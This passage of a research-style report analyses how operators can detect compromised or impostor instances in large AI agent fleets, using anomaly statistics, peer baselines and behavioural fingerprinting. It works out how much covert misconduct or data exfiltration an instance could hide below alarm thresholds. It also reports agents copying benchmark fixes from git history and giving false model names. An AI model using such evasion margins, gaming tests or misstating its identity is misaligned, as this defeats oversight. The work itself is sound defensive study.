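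An operator can reduce the risk by storing action records separately from the full transcripts. For most attribution, it needs the instance's identifier, the tool, the time and the destination. It can keep the list that connects instances to people elsewhere, encrypt the transcripts, delete them sooner than the action records, and let investigators open one only after an alarm. But some personal data has to remain. A strict privacy policy would remove data like the user names and network addresses that OpenAI lost, and without such data nobody can tell who created a key.

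Early deletion can also destroy evidence. OpenAI connected its agents with the Hugging Face break-in 69 days after the first note appeared on the agents' message board, so a 30-day limit would have erased the transcript of that note. Those agents were in training or testing, where keeping transcripts for a long time probably does little harm to privacy. For agents that handle customers' data, it seems reasonable to keep the record of actions for about a year and the transcripts for a much shorter time, and to accept that investigators will sometimes be too late to read the agent's reasoning.

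## How different must one instance be to stand out from its peers?

Once each instance has its own record, the operator can score every instance by how unusual its behaviour is and investigate the highest scores. A convenient unit is the standard deviation, which measures how widely honest instances' scores spread around their average. In a fleet of 100,000, an instance has to score nearly five standard deviations above the average before its score alone is strong evidence against it. A slight but persistent oddity can add up to that much over thousands of actions, but so can the effects of an unusual task.

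### Why 99% accuracy isn't enough

Suppose a detector catches 99% of deviant instances and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. In the coding fleet, where ten of the 100,000 instances are deviant, it would flag about ten deviant instances and 1,000 honest ones, so its precision (the share of alarms that are correct) would be about 1%.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) is about software that searches computer logs for break-ins, but its argument applies to any search for something rare. Axelsson introduces the argument with a medical test that is 99% accurate, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, and expecting something closer to 99% is the base-rate fallacy.

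The false-alarm rate is the share of honest instances that the detector flags. The detector catches 9.9 deviant instances on average, so for half of its alarms to be right (50% precision), it can raise at most 9.9 false alarms among 99,990 honest instances, or about 1 in 10,000. For 90% precision, the limit is about 1 in 91,000. The catch rate affects precision much less. A detector that catches only 70% of deviant instances, but has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, has a precision of 41%.

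Even 50% precision may be too low in practice. Axelsson cites research suggesting that most people who run power stations and paper mills would stop trusting an alarm that is wrong half the time. Axelsson also compared published results for intrusion detectors, and those that looked for unusual behaviour had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high for a small office network. These detectors date from the 1990s and newer ones may well be better, but their precision still depends on how rare intrusions are.

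The required false-alarm rate also depends on what the operator counts as one check. If the detector checks every instance once a day, a rate of 1 in 10,000 produces ten false alarms daily. That adds up to 300 in a month, during which the fleet may have had only ten deviant instances. If the detector judges each action separately and every instance takes 100 actions a day, the same rate produces 1,000 false alarms daily. A published false-alarm rate therefore means little without its unit, such as per action or per instance per day.

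If a second detector, also 99% accurate, examines only the 1,010 flagged instances, it should clear all but ten of the honest ones and keep nearly all the deviant ones, which raises precision to about 50%. This assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, but an honest instance with a strange task may well look suspicious to both. Operators also have to decide how quickly to act on an alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" for responding to signals, since acting on every one is costly and ignoring them all makes the detector useless.

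### The most unusual honest instance

In a large enough fleet, some honest instance will look very strange by chance. How strange can be estimated if honest scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The chance that one honest score exceeds a high level t is then roughly e^(−t²/2), leaving out a less important factor. Among N honest instances, about N × e^(−t²/2) should exceed it. This number falls to one when t²/2 equals ln N, the natural logarithm of N, so the largest honest score should be near

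t = √(2 ln N).

This gives 3.7 standard deviations for a thousand instances, 4.8 for 100,000 and 5.3 for a million. A score of 4 would therefore stand out in a fleet of a thousand, but about three honest instances should exceed it in a fleet of 100,000.

Omitting the factor makes the formula's estimate slightly too high. The largest of 100,000 honest scores is typically about 4.4 standard deviations above average, and the chance that at least one exceeds 4.8 is about 8%, so 4.8 is a reasonable alarm level. However, a deviant instance's score also varies by chance, so an instance with an expected score of 4.8 would cross that level only half the time. For a 99% chance of detection, its expected score would have to be about 7.1.

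All these figures assume a bell curve, and many measures of agent behaviour don't follow one. Counts such as files opened or messages sent often have a long tail of high values. If honest scores follow an exponential distribution, whose tail shrinks more slowly than a bell curve's, the largest of 100,000 scores is about 11 standard deviations above the average. An alarm set at 4.8 standard deviations would then produce about 300 false alarms. Setting the level from the scores of past instances is safer, but estimating a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 takes records from many tens of thousands of instances that the operator has good reason to think were honest.

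### How small differences add up

A deviant instance doesn't have to do anything dramatic to stand out if it keeps behaving slightly differently. Suppose that each of its actions scores δ standard deviations higher than an honest action, on average. After n actions its total is higher by nδ. The random variation in the total grows only as √n, because high and low scores partly cancel out. Measured against that variation, the gap is nδ/√n, or δ√n. It reaches the alarm level √(2 ln N) when

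n = 2 ln N / δ².

| Shift per action (δ) | Actions needed, fleet of 1,000 | Fleet of 100,000 | Fleet of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55 | 92 | 111 |
| 0.1 | 1,400 | 2,300 | 2,800 |
| 0.01 | 138,000 | 230,000 | 276,000 |

The number of actions needed to detect a shift depends far more on the size of the shift than on the size of the fleet. A shift one tenth as large takes a hundred times as many actions to detect, while a fleet a thousand times larger takes only twice as many. The numbers in the table are for a 50% chance of an alarm. A 99% chance with δ = 0.1 in the coding fleet takes about 5,100 actions.

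Many instances don't run that long. An instance that finishes its task in 200 actions would need a shift of at least 0.34 per action to reach the alarm level. The operator can sometimes detect smaller shifts by combining the records of several instances, such as all those that worked on the same customer's code. This should help if the customer's files contain the hostile text, but not if sampling produced a rare action in one instance.

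Adding up scores also works badly for detecting a single harmful act. Suppose an instance takes 2,300 actions and one of them, the theft of a password, scores 6. This adds only about 0.13 standard deviations to the instance's total. The operator could look at the highest-scoring individual actions instead, but the whole fleet takes 230 million actions in that time, and by the formula, the highest score among the honest ones would be about 6.2. A sudden theft may escape both methods unless the operator already knows that this kind of action is dangerous and has a rule against it.

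### Knowing that deviants exist without knowing which they are

An operator can sometimes tell that a fleet contains deviant instances without being able to identify any of them. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) develops a test for doing so, based on a story told by the statistician John Tukey. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, meaning that a result so extreme would occur by chance 5% of the time. But chance alone would produce 12.5 such results on average, so a count of 11 is no evidence that any of the effects are real.

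Tukey's idea was to test whether the number of significant results is itself surprising. Donoho and Jin repeat this comparison at many levels of significance, α, and take the largest result:

HC = the maximum over α of √N × (share of scores significant at α − α) / √(α(1 − α)).

HC stands for "higher criticism", Tukey's name for the idea. A large value means the fleet has more high scores than expected if every instance were honest.

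In one simulation, Donoho and Jin drew a million scores and raised 1,000 of them by about two standard deviations. The largest unraised score is typically around five, so the raised scores don't stand out individually. But about 1,350 unraised scores, give or take 37, exceed three by chance, and the raised ones add about 170 more. If each score belonged to an instance, an operator who saw this excess could be confident that something was wrong with the fleet. But only about one in nine of the instances above three would be deviant, so the operator wouldn't know which ones to stop.

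How large the shift must be depends on how rare the deviant instances are. Donoho and Jin write the deviant share as N^(−β) and the shift as √(2r ln N), so a higher β means rarer deviants and a higher r means a larger shift. Their test can reveal the presence of deviants if r is greater than

- β − 1/2, when β is between 1/2 and 3/4
- (1 − √(1 − β))², when β is between 3/4 and 1.

Below this boundary, every test becomes no better than guessing as the fleet grows. *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021) credits the boundary to Ingster, and to Jin, who found it independently.

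In the coding fleet, one instance in 10,000 is deviant. This fraction equals 100,000^(−0.8), so β is 0.8. The boundary for r is then (1 − √0.2)², or about 0.31, which corresponds to a shift of about 2.65 standard deviations. *Rare and Weak effects in Large-Scale Inference* (Jin and Ke, 2014) gives two further thresholds. An operator can identify most of the deviant instances if r is greater than β, a shift of about 4.3 here. To identify all of them without mistakes, r must exceed (1 + √(1 − β))², a shift of about 6.9. Between 2.65 and 4.3, an operator can therefore, in theory, learn that the fleet has deviant members but not which ones they are.

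These thresholds apply as fleets grow without limit, and 2.65 is too optimistic for a fleet of 100,000. About 0.5 honest scores should exceed 4.4 by chance, and ten deviant instances with a shift of 2.65 would add only about 0.4, too few to notice. Donoho and Jin warn that the number of scores needed near the boundary can become enormous. The test becomes useful with a shift of 4. About three honest scores would then exceed 4 by chance, and the deviant instances would add about five. An honest fleet would produce eight or more such scores less than 2% of the time.

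Higher criticism also has little advantage over looking at the largest score when deviants are this rare, because the two methods have the same detection boundary for β of 3/4 or more. In a fleet of 100,000, higher criticism should start to do better once there are more than about 18 deviant instances.

The theory assumes that honest scores are normal and independent of one another. Donoho and Jin found the same boundary for some other distributions, including one with exponential noise, but the operator has to know which distribution applies. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2014) discusses genetic data in which the scores of irrelevant genes often don't follow the theoretical distribution. It corrects for this by rescaling all the scores using their observed average and spread, and fleet operators could do the same with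 their instances' scores.

The assumption that scores are independent is probably the bigger problem for a fleet. Jin and Ke show that correlation between scores needn't change the boundary for detecting deviants much, but they assume that each score is directly related to only a few others and that the pattern of these relationships is known. Copies of one agent often react to the same event. If a package server fails and 5,000 coding agents start retrying their downloads, thousands of scores may rise together, and the test will correctly detect a change in the fleet even though no instance is deviant.

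An alarm about the whole fleet can still be useful. Even without knowing which instances are misbehaving, the operator could replace credentials, require approval for risky actions or read a random sample of transcripts.

### How much a careful deviant can hide

The same arithmetic also gives the amount of misconduct that an instance can hide. Engineers have studied this problem as covert communication, in which a sender tries to pass a message over a noisy channel without a warden noticing that anyone is transmitting. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) proves that the sender can safely transmit a number of bits proportional to √n in n uses of the channel, a result known as the square-root law. A sender who tries to transmit much more will eventually either be caught or garble the message.

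The proof is based on how far the signal shifts the warden's readings from pure noise. For a weak signal of power P, each use of the channel gives the warden evidence proportional to P², so n uses give evidence proportional to nP². To keep the total constant as n grows, the sender must reduce P in proportion to 1/√n. The length of the message can then grow only in proportion to n × 1/√n, which is √n.

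*Covert Communication Gains from Adversary's Ignorance of Transmission Time* (2014) extended the law to a sender who secretly chooses one of T time slots. The warden must now watch every slot and, because noise alone can make one of many slots loud, must raise the alarm threshold to avoid false alarms. This lets the sender transmit a number of bits proportional to √(n log T). An operator who watches N instances has nearly the same problem, with instances in place of time slots.

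The formula for accumulated evidence implies that a deviant instance in the coding fleet can hide a total of about √(2n ln N) before it has an even chance of setting off the alarm. If the data an honest agent sends out varies by one kilobyte per action, a deviant instance could send about 480 extra kilobytes over 10,000 actions and about 4,800 over a million. The total it can hide keeps growing with the number of actions, even though the amount per action falls, in this case by a factor of ten.

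This limit does almost nothing to protect passwords. A password might take up 20 bytes, so 480 kilobytes is enough for 24,000 of them. The square-root law is more useful against harm that requires moving a lot of data, such as copying a large database or a model's weights.

The law also assumes that the warden knows the normal noise level. *Covert Communication with Finite Blocklength in AWGN Channels* (2017) cites earlier work showing that a sender can transmit at a constant rate if the warden is unsure of this level, so the total grows in proportion to n. A real fleet may be closer to this case, because new tasks and software updates keep changing what is normal. The law doesn't depend on the bell curve, since *Covert Communication Over Additive-Noise Channels* (2024) studies it for more general kinds of noise. A deviant instance can stay within the limit only if it knows roughly how its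 peers behave and can imitate them.

### Which instances count as peers?

The average and spread used so far come from the whole fleet, which is often a poor comparison group. Suppose 500 of the coding agents do security audits that require opening many password files. If the ten deviant instances open just as many, comparing each instance with the whole fleet flags all 510, and about 2% of the alarms are correct. Comparing each instance with others that have similar tasks does not flag the auditors, but still flags a deviant instance assigned to fix a web page.

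Differences between tasks also limit what an operator can gain by waiting. The formula for accumulated evidence assumes that an honest instance's oddities cancel out over time, but an unusual task can push every action in the same direction. Suppose these task effects vary between honest instances with a standard deviation of 0.1 per action, and a deviant instance has an additional shift of 0.1. After 2,300 actions, the deviant's total is still 4.8 units above average, as before. But the honest instances' totals now have a standard deviation of 4.9 units instead of 1, so the deviant is only about one standard deviation above average, and it will stay there however long the operator waits. Only a better-matched peer group can reduce the variation between honest instances.

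In a very narrow group, a misbehaving instance may be unable to score high enough to stand out. If the operator includes the instance when calculating the group's average and standard deviation, its misbehaviour inflates both. In a group of m instances, no score can then exceed (m − 1)/√m. This limit is 2.8 in a group of ten, however badly the instance behaves, and a score of 4.8 requires at least 25 members.

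The operator can remove this ceiling by leaving the instance out of its own baseline, but a handful of peers still gives only a rough estimate of the normal spread. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) gives a formula for the false-alarm rate when the baseline is a limited number of past observations, and it applies equally well to peers. An alarm set at three standard deviations in either direction should flag 0.27% of honest instances, but with only ten peers as the baseline it flags about 1.9%, which would be 1,900 false alarms in the coding fleet.

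The operator should group instances by information they can't influence, such as the tasks they received and the tools they were given. If the operator groups them by what they did, a misbehaving instance that opens many password files may be grouped with instances doing security audits and look normal. Grouping by customer is also risky, because hostile text in one customer's files could affect the whole group.

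A monitor can also compare an instance with its own past behaviour. Helm and colleagues tested a version of this on a whole system of five agents based on GPT-4o-mini, which answered questions from memory and learned from one another while some of the correct answers changed. A baseline fixed early in the run produced repeated false alarms as the agents learned, but a moving baseline covering the latest 200 rounds avoided most of them.

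But the moving baseline also adjusted to gradual misbehaviour. When one agent switched to a planted answer over 10 rounds, the alarm went off, but when the switch took 800 rounds, the system mostly stayed within the limits. The researchers also simulated up to 100,000 agents, with a simple program in place of the language model. In one simulation, 100 bad agents spread the planted answer to 57% of the honest ones without raising more alarms than a clean system. The method tracks the system as a whole, so even a correct alarm doesn't identify the agent responsible. Tracking each agent separately would, but the alarm threshold would then have to rise with the number of agents, N, as √(2 ln N).

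### Comparing groups of agents with Hodoscope

All of these calculations require a score, so somebody has to decide what to measure. An operator who only counts opened password files won't notice an instance that sabotages tests. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) presents a tool for finding suspicious behaviour without specifying it in advance. The tool shows a human reviewer which actions are more common in one group of agents than in others, and the reviewer decides whether they are harmful.

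Hodoscope first splits each transcript into individual actions. A language model then summarises what the agent did in each action and why, in two short lines that leave out details such as file names. Another model turns each summary into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers, so that similar summaries get similar numbers. Hodoscope uses these embeddings to place the actions on a flat map, with similar actions close together. While drawing the map, it repeats actions from smaller groups so that the largest group doesn't dominate.

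Next, Hodoscope estimates how densely each group's actions cover every part of the map. For group g at point p, the density difference is

Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − (1/(K − 1)) × the sum of f_h(p) over all other groups h,

where f is the estimated density and K is the number of groups. In words, it is the group's own density minus the average density of the others. The map shows positive values in red, and the reviewer can click on any point there to read the original action.

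For reviewers who prefer a list, Hodoscope ranks the actions, starting with the one that has the largest density difference. To choose each next action, it multiplies a weight based on each remaining action's density difference by that action's distance to the nearest one already listed, then picks the action with the highest product. This keeps reviewers from reading many similar actions.

Zhong and colleagues tested the tool on more than 63,000 actions from three coding benchmarks. In Commit0, agents rewrite code that the benchmark's makers removed from a project. In ImpossibleBench, agents can't pass the tasks without cheating. In SWE-bench, agents fix known software faults. For one model, iQuest-Coder-V1, an outdated SWE-bench setup had given agents access to the correct fixes. The researchers repeated each test ten times on random halves of the data and counted how many actions a reviewer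 would read before reaching a confirmed case of misbehaviour.

| Benchmark | Groups | Share of the target group's actions that were misbehaviour | Position of first confirmed case, Hodoscope | Position in random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | MiniMax-M2.5 against 14 other models | 17.3% | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | GPT-5 on impossible tasks against GPT-5 on the original tasks | 1.1% | 4 | 91 |
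| SWE-bench | iQuest-Coder-V1 against four other models | 3.3% | 3 | 29 |

So a reviewer had to read at most about four actions, 6 to 23 times fewer than in random order. The shares in the table are based on strict rules, such as counting only edits to test files, so some misbehaviour may have appeared earlier.

Commit0 had a new problem, which was that the project's version history still contained the code the agents were supposed to rewrite, and some agents looked it up and copied it. After the maintainers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 points each. All the scores are multiples of about 6.25 points, which suggests that there were only 16 tasks, so a loss of 12 points may be just two tasks. MiniMax-M2.5's drop is harder to attribute to chance, especially since its runs took almost four times as long once it could no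 longer copy.

An AI judge might have missed this kind of cheating. The researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 an action from SWE-bench in which an agent used `git log`, a command that lists a project's past changes, to find the correct fix. The judge called it "a routine investigation step", but recognised the problem immediately when the researchers described the known exploit. This was only one example, but the mistake is understandable because honest programmers use the command all the time.

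Zhong and colleagues also gave AI judges six examples of cheating that they had found with Hodoscope. The examples helped two older models but made a stronger one, GPT-5.4-mini, worse: at a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught 58% of the cheating, down from 86%. Even a judge that caught 86% would be of little use for the coding fleet, where a 5% false-alarm rate means 5,000 false alarms for about nine correct ones.

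The summaries mattered for the same reason as peer groups. Without them, actions tended to cluster by project instead of by purpose, and the first confirmed case on SWE-bench moved from position 3 to position 31. Comparing groups mattered less consistently. When the researchers ranked actions only by how common they were within the target group, the results were about as good on Commit0 and SWE-bench but much worse on ImpossibleBench. These positions apply only if the reviewer is already looking at the right group. Someone who had to check all 15 models on Commit0 would have had more to read.

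Hodoscope's main limitation for a fleet operator is that it compares groups, such as different models or sets of tasks, and a fleet of copies has no obvious groups. The operator could compare this week with last week, or one version of the system prompt with another, but a single deviant instance would be a tiny part of any such group. If each instance were its own group, each group would have too few actions to estimate density reliably.

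Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that misbehaviour in a single run may not form a visible cluster. The smallest cluster whose size they report, the `git log` actions on SWE-bench, made up 2.0% of the group's actions. The rarest misbehaviour they measured occurred at a rate of 1.1%, on ImpossibleBench. If each of the ten deviant coding agents spent 1% of its actions on stealing passwords, the thefts would make up one in a million of the fleet's actions.

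Cost is a smaller obstacle. Processing 11,855 actions cost about $35, so processing ten million a day would cost roughly $30,000 a day, and cheaper models worked nearly as well in the tests. An operator could save more by running Hodoscope on a sample to discover new kinds of misbehaviour, then searching the whole fleet's records for each kind with a simple rule. A rule for a specific harmful action can have a much lower false-alarm rate than a general measure of strangeness, and it can identify an instance that took that action only once.

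## Do agents have behavioural fingerprints, and what do these identify?

AI agents have behavioural fingerprints, and in several 2026 experiments researchers used them to identify the correct model or harness more than 90% of the time. But all legitimate instances in a fleet have the same model and harness, so they share a fingerprint. A fingerprint can therefore expose an impostor, such as a different model running under a stolen credential. It helps much less with detecting a compromised instance, which is still the same model in the same harness.

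### Digital DNA and other signs of a bot

The idea comes partly from research on social bots. Early detectors examined one account at a time, using features such as its age, how many accounts it followed and when it posted. An account that posts at all hours of the day and night, for example, probably doesn't belong to one person. Bot makers responded with more plausible profiles and schedules, and some researchers began comparing accounts with one another instead.

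Cresci and colleagues introduced one such method, "digital DNA", in 2016. It represents each account's actions as a string of letters. On Twitter, A can stand for a new post, C for a reply and T for a repost, so a post followed by two reposts and a reply becomes ATTC. The method then finds the longest run of letters shared by every account in a group. Among real people, this run quickly gets shorter as the group grows, because their habits differ. Bots that use the same software can share very long runs even in large groups, so the method flags accounts that do.

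Digital DNA treats similar behaviour as a sign of misbehaviour, which makes no sense in a fleet of copies. If R stands for reading a file, E for editing one and T for running a test, thousands of honest coding agents will share long sequences such as RRETET. An operator could reverse the rule and flag the instance that shares least with its peers, but an honest instance with an unusual task would also match them poorly. The string might not reveal a theft, since reading a password file is recorded as R, just as reading any other file is. A separate letter for sensitive files would help, but only if the operator already knew which files were sensitive.

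### How a trace identifies a model

Agent fingerprinting means trying to identify which known model or harness produced a trace. Researchers record traces from known agents, reduce each trace to a list of numbers called features, and train a classifier to recognise each agent's typical values. The classifier then matches a new trace to the agent with the closest values.

Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, did this with 14 models that browsed the web through the same harness. Each model attempted 1,050 tasks, either answering questions from Wikipedia or finding products on Amazon. A script on each page recorded when the model clicked, scrolled, pressed a key or changed page. The researchers computed 41 features from each trace, such as the average time between clicks and the share of clicks that landed on links. Their best classifier was XGBoost, which combines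 many small decision trees. They trained it on half of the tasks and tested it on another quarter.

The paper measures success with the F1 score, which is high only if the classifier finds most of a model's traces and rarely attributes other models' traces to it. The average over all 14 models, called macro F1, was between 73% and 79% depending on the set of tasks, compared with about 7% for guessing. The introduction gives a macro F1 of up to 96%, but this is the score for a single model, Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set of tasks.

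The classifier also needs a fairly long trace. Macro F1 was 27% after 10 recorded events, 56% after 50 and 72% after 100. An impostor sent to take a single file could finish before the trace is long enough.

Timing was the most informative evidence, especially how long an agent paused and how much its pauses varied. Adding random delays between actions made a classifier trained on ordinary traces much less accurate, but one retrained on delayed traces recovered most of its accuracy. It relied more on features that the delays didn't affect, such as where the agent clicked and which keys it pressed. So an operator who notices that timings have changed can probably still identify the model if there are labelled examples with the new timings to retrain on.

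Other changes had similar effects. In the table, the scores for changed conditions come from a classifier that had seen only the original conditions.

| What changed | Number of models | Score from guessing | Original conditions | Changed conditions | After training on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The set of tasks, on the same website | 14 | 7% | 73–79% | 41–56% | 71–81% |
| The website | 14 | 7% | 71–81% | 26–30% | Not reported |
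| The harness | 6 | 17% | 80–83% | 10–21% | 74–81% |
| The prompt, which now prescribed a browsing procedure | 4 | 25% | 92% | 44% | 89–91% |

When the harness changed, the classifier did no better than guessing. The two harnesses gave the model different information, since one provided only screenshots and the other added the text of the page's code. The fingerprint therefore identifies a combination of model and harness. A fleet operator can collect reference traces in the harness that the fleet uses, but a harness update could make those references useless for the whole fleet at once.

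An impostor may also run a model that the classifier has never seen. Lugoloobi and colleagues left each model out of the training data in turn and measured how often a trace from that model looked less familiar to the classifier than a trace from a known model. Chance is 50%. Most models scored above 60%, and the best result was 84%. Seed-2.0-Lite, which was the easiest model to recognise when it was included in the training data, scored below 50% on three of the four sets of tasks. An operator therefore could not rely on the classifier to notice an unfamiliar model.

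### Telling the harness from the model

Whole agent products can be easier to tell apart than models. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built a website with seven test pages, sent six web agents through it 30 times each, and also recorded 30 human visitors. Some pages contained small difficulties, such as a button that appeared only when the mouse hovered over a panel.

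The researchers trained a separate classifier on each kind of evidence. Accuracy was 86% for request timing, 77% for the settings of the encrypted connection (TLS), 82% for the headers browsers send with each request, and 100% for behaviour on the page. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT had almost identical connection settings and headers, but moved the mouse and typed slightly differently. Another agent, Skyvern, filled in forms without pressing any keys.

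Three of the six agents, including Skyvern, ran on the same model, GPT-5.4-mini. The classifier still separated them perfectly, so it must have relied on differences between their harnesses. The 100% accuracy is less impressive because all the runs used one website and one prompt, and the researchers didn't test later versions of the agents.

Some network evidence may not identify the agent. The six agents fell into two groups by the order in which they listed their preferred encryption methods, but Kang and colleagues think this probably reflects the computer on which each agent ran. In a fleet spread over two types of server, honest instances could differ in the same way. The researchers also acknowledge that their method would treat two agents as the same system if they had identical backends and decision-making, as any two legitimate members of a fleet do.

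Outsiders can set up a decoy that an attacking agent will want to use. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy services with "gates", steps that an agent must complete to get what it wants. One kind of gate requires a written justification, because models differ in wording and in the details they include. Harnesses affect the writing less, so other gates test technical behaviour, such as how a harness hides secrets in a tool's output or how long it waits for a slow command.

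This method identified the correct model out of 15 about 90% of the time, and the correct harness out of four in 92% of runs. The figure for models includes agents that gave their model's name when prompted for it at a gate. But agents' own statements are not enough to identify them, because agents gave at least one false name in 32% of runs.

### Identity checks on coding agents

The coding fleet's operator doesn't have to wait for revealing behaviour and can give an instance a test. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, designed one called LIDAR, for cases where a remote service might be supplying a different model from the one it advertises. LIDAR consists of three small programming jobs, each in two versions:

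- The agent fixes a faulty function. One version tells it to run a test afterwards, and the other leaves this to the agent.
- The agent runs a test before and after a repair. In one version, the first test fails with a temporary error, and the researchers record whether the agent retries immediately or investigates.
- The agent follows a written specification. In one version, a test supplied with the code contradicts it.

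LIDAR turns the six runs into 272 features, such as whether the agent tested its code after the last edit, and compares these features with those of reference runs from known models in the same harness. Among 24 models, it identified the right model 91%, 96% or 99% of the time, depending on the harness.

These figures assume that the true model is one of the 24. Wang and colleagues also ran a test with only 16 models registered, using some of the others as unregistered models. LIDAR mistook an unregistered model for a registered one in 12–15% of cases and correctly recognised registered models in only 71–76%. At a similar failure rate, 24,000–29,000 honest instances in the coding fleet would fail the check. An operator has only one claimed model to verify, which should be easier than choosing among 16. But even 50% precision would require a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 10,000, more than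 2,000 times lower than the failure rate in this test. LIDAR is better suited to checking an instance that is already under suspicion, and even then a dishonest provider could train a substitute to imitate the expected model.

In *AgentTrace*, Zhao, Wu and Zhang (2026) identify a model by how it recovers from its mistakes. They ask an agent to copy an awkward string of characters into a tool's input field. Models split text into tokens in different ways, and some add a stray space or mishandle a special character, so the tool rejects the input. The agent then sees the error message and tries again, and the order in which it tries fixes helps identify the model.

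The classifier treats the repairs as a Markov chain, in which the probability of each step depends only on the previous one. Suppose after shortening the string, model A shortens it again 60% of the time and model B does so 20% of the time. Three such repetitions are then 0.6³/0.2³, or 27, times as likely to come from A as from B. Combining this evidence over many strings can separate models that behave similarly on any one of them.

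Zhao and colleagues tested six models, five of which were told to pretend to be the sixth, GPT-4o. AgentTrace identified the right model in 65% of trials with one string, 93% with ten and 96% with 50. It needed the order of the repairs to tell apart two sizes of Llama 3 that split text in the same way. Accuracy was 50% with only their first errors, no better than chance, but adding the repairs raised it to 93%. The larger model tended to correct the special characters, while the smaller one often got stuck repeating the same kind of fix.

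AgentTrace may work less well on current models. All six models in the test are fairly old, and newer ones may make too few copying errors to leave a useful trace. AgentTrace also wouldn't distinguish between two honest coding agents, because they have the same weights, unlike the two Llama models.

### A test for whether the model has changed

An operator who knows which model should be running can use a two-sample test instead of a list of candidates. The test compares answers from the reference model with answers from the instance to check whether they differ by more than chance would explain.

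Suppose the operator asks both for a random number between one and ten, and both only ever answer "seven" or "three". In ten attempts, the reference model answers "seven" eight times and the instance does so five times. One way to measure the gap is to count how often pairs of answers agree:

gap = agreement within the first set + agreement within the second set − 2 × agreement between the sets.

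Two answers drawn with replacement from the reference set agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two drawn the same way from the instance's set agree with probability 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. An answer from one set agrees with an answer from the other with probability 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5. The gap is therefore 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18. It would be zero if the two sets had the same proportions.

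To find out whether a gap of 0.18 is large, the operator pools all 20 answers, splits them at random into two groups of ten, and computes the gap again. Repeating this many times shows how large the gap tends to be when both groups have the same source. About 35% of these random splits would produce a gap of at least 0.18, so the answers are no real evidence of a different model. With 100 answers from each source in the same proportions, only about one split in 70,000 would produce a gap that large. Even that isn't conclusive if the operator tests all 100,000 instances, because one or two honest ones should produce an equally extreme result by chance.

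Answers are usually much longer than one word, so Model Equality Testing compares texts position by position and measures how much they match. Wang and colleagues adapted it to choose the closest of many references and used it as a comparison for LIDAR. It found the right model out of 24 in 67–81% of cases, but this doesn't show how well it does the simpler task of telling whether two sources are the same.

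Comparing the agents' answers with stored reference answers, rather than with each other's, could also reveal that a provider had quietly replaced the model behind all 100,000 coding agents.

An official model update or a new system prompt can also change an instance's answers, so a difference doesn't prove wrongdoing. Matching answers don't prove good behaviour either. LIDAR starts each run in a fresh session without stored memory, which makes the runs easier to compare. But an instance whose memory an attacker has poisoned should pass, because the test leaves that memory out.

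### What timing showed on Moltbook

Some agents on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, had attracted wide attention by claiming to be conscious or founding a religion. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used the timing of posts to investigate whether people had prompted them to do it. The agents ran on OpenClaw, a program that wakes an agent on a schedule, which Li took to be every four hours or more. Li reasoned that an agent acting alone would post at regular intervals, while human prompting would make the intervals irregular.

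The measure was the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the intervals between posts divided by their average. Intervals of 4, 4, 4.2 and 3.8 hours average 4 hours and have a coefficient of about 0.04. Intervals of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 15.7 hours also average 4 hours, but their coefficient is about 1.7.

Li required at least five posts to classify an agent, and only 9,838 of the 55,932 agents had that many. Of these, Li classified 15.3% as autonomous because their coefficient was below 0.5, and 54.8% as human-influenced because theirs was above 1.0. The rest fell in between.

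Li didn't know any agent's true status, so the labels needed other support, and the content of the posts didn't provide it. Signs such as promotional language had no significant association with timing (P = 0.20), and neither did the characteristics of the agents' owners. Li interprets this as evidence that timing and content capture different aspects of human influence. That's possible, but we would expect the same result if irregular timing had little to do with human influence.

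The main support comes from a 44-hour shutdown after a security breach, when Moltbook reset every agent's login token. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% were irregular, which Li compares with 36.9% overall. But Li also counts 54.8% of classified agents as irregular, so the contrast is probably smaller than it looks. Elsewhere in the paper, Li reports the opposite result, that agents on a schedule resumed before human operators returned. Since owners had to restore access after the reset, a quick return might only mean that an agent had an attentive owner.

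A second study, *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), gives further reason to doubt the link between irregular timing and human control. It followed Moltbook for 40 days and examined the 100 most active agents that were still running at the end. It classified 99 of them as irregular, yet they were plainly automated. Their median interval between actions was under four minutes, and the busiest agent carried out 58,995 actions with a median interval of 0.012 seconds, which is too fast for a person. Their timing was probably irregular because they worked in rapid bursts with long pauses in between, like the second set of intervals above.

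The two studies aren't directly comparable, because Zerhoudi and colleagues counted comments as well as posts, set the threshold for "irregular" at 0.7, and looked only at very active agents. They also describe a default schedule of 30 minutes instead of four hours. Still, their result shows that software can easily produce irregular timing without a person's help. In the coding fleet, an agent waiting for slow tests would also look irregular, so a departure from that agent's usual rhythm would be more informative than irregularity alone.

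### Comparing an instance with its own past

The most useful baseline for a compromised instance is often its own earlier behaviour. Its model, harness and customer were the same before it read the hostile text, so this comparison avoids many of the harmless differences that would appear in a comparison with its peers.

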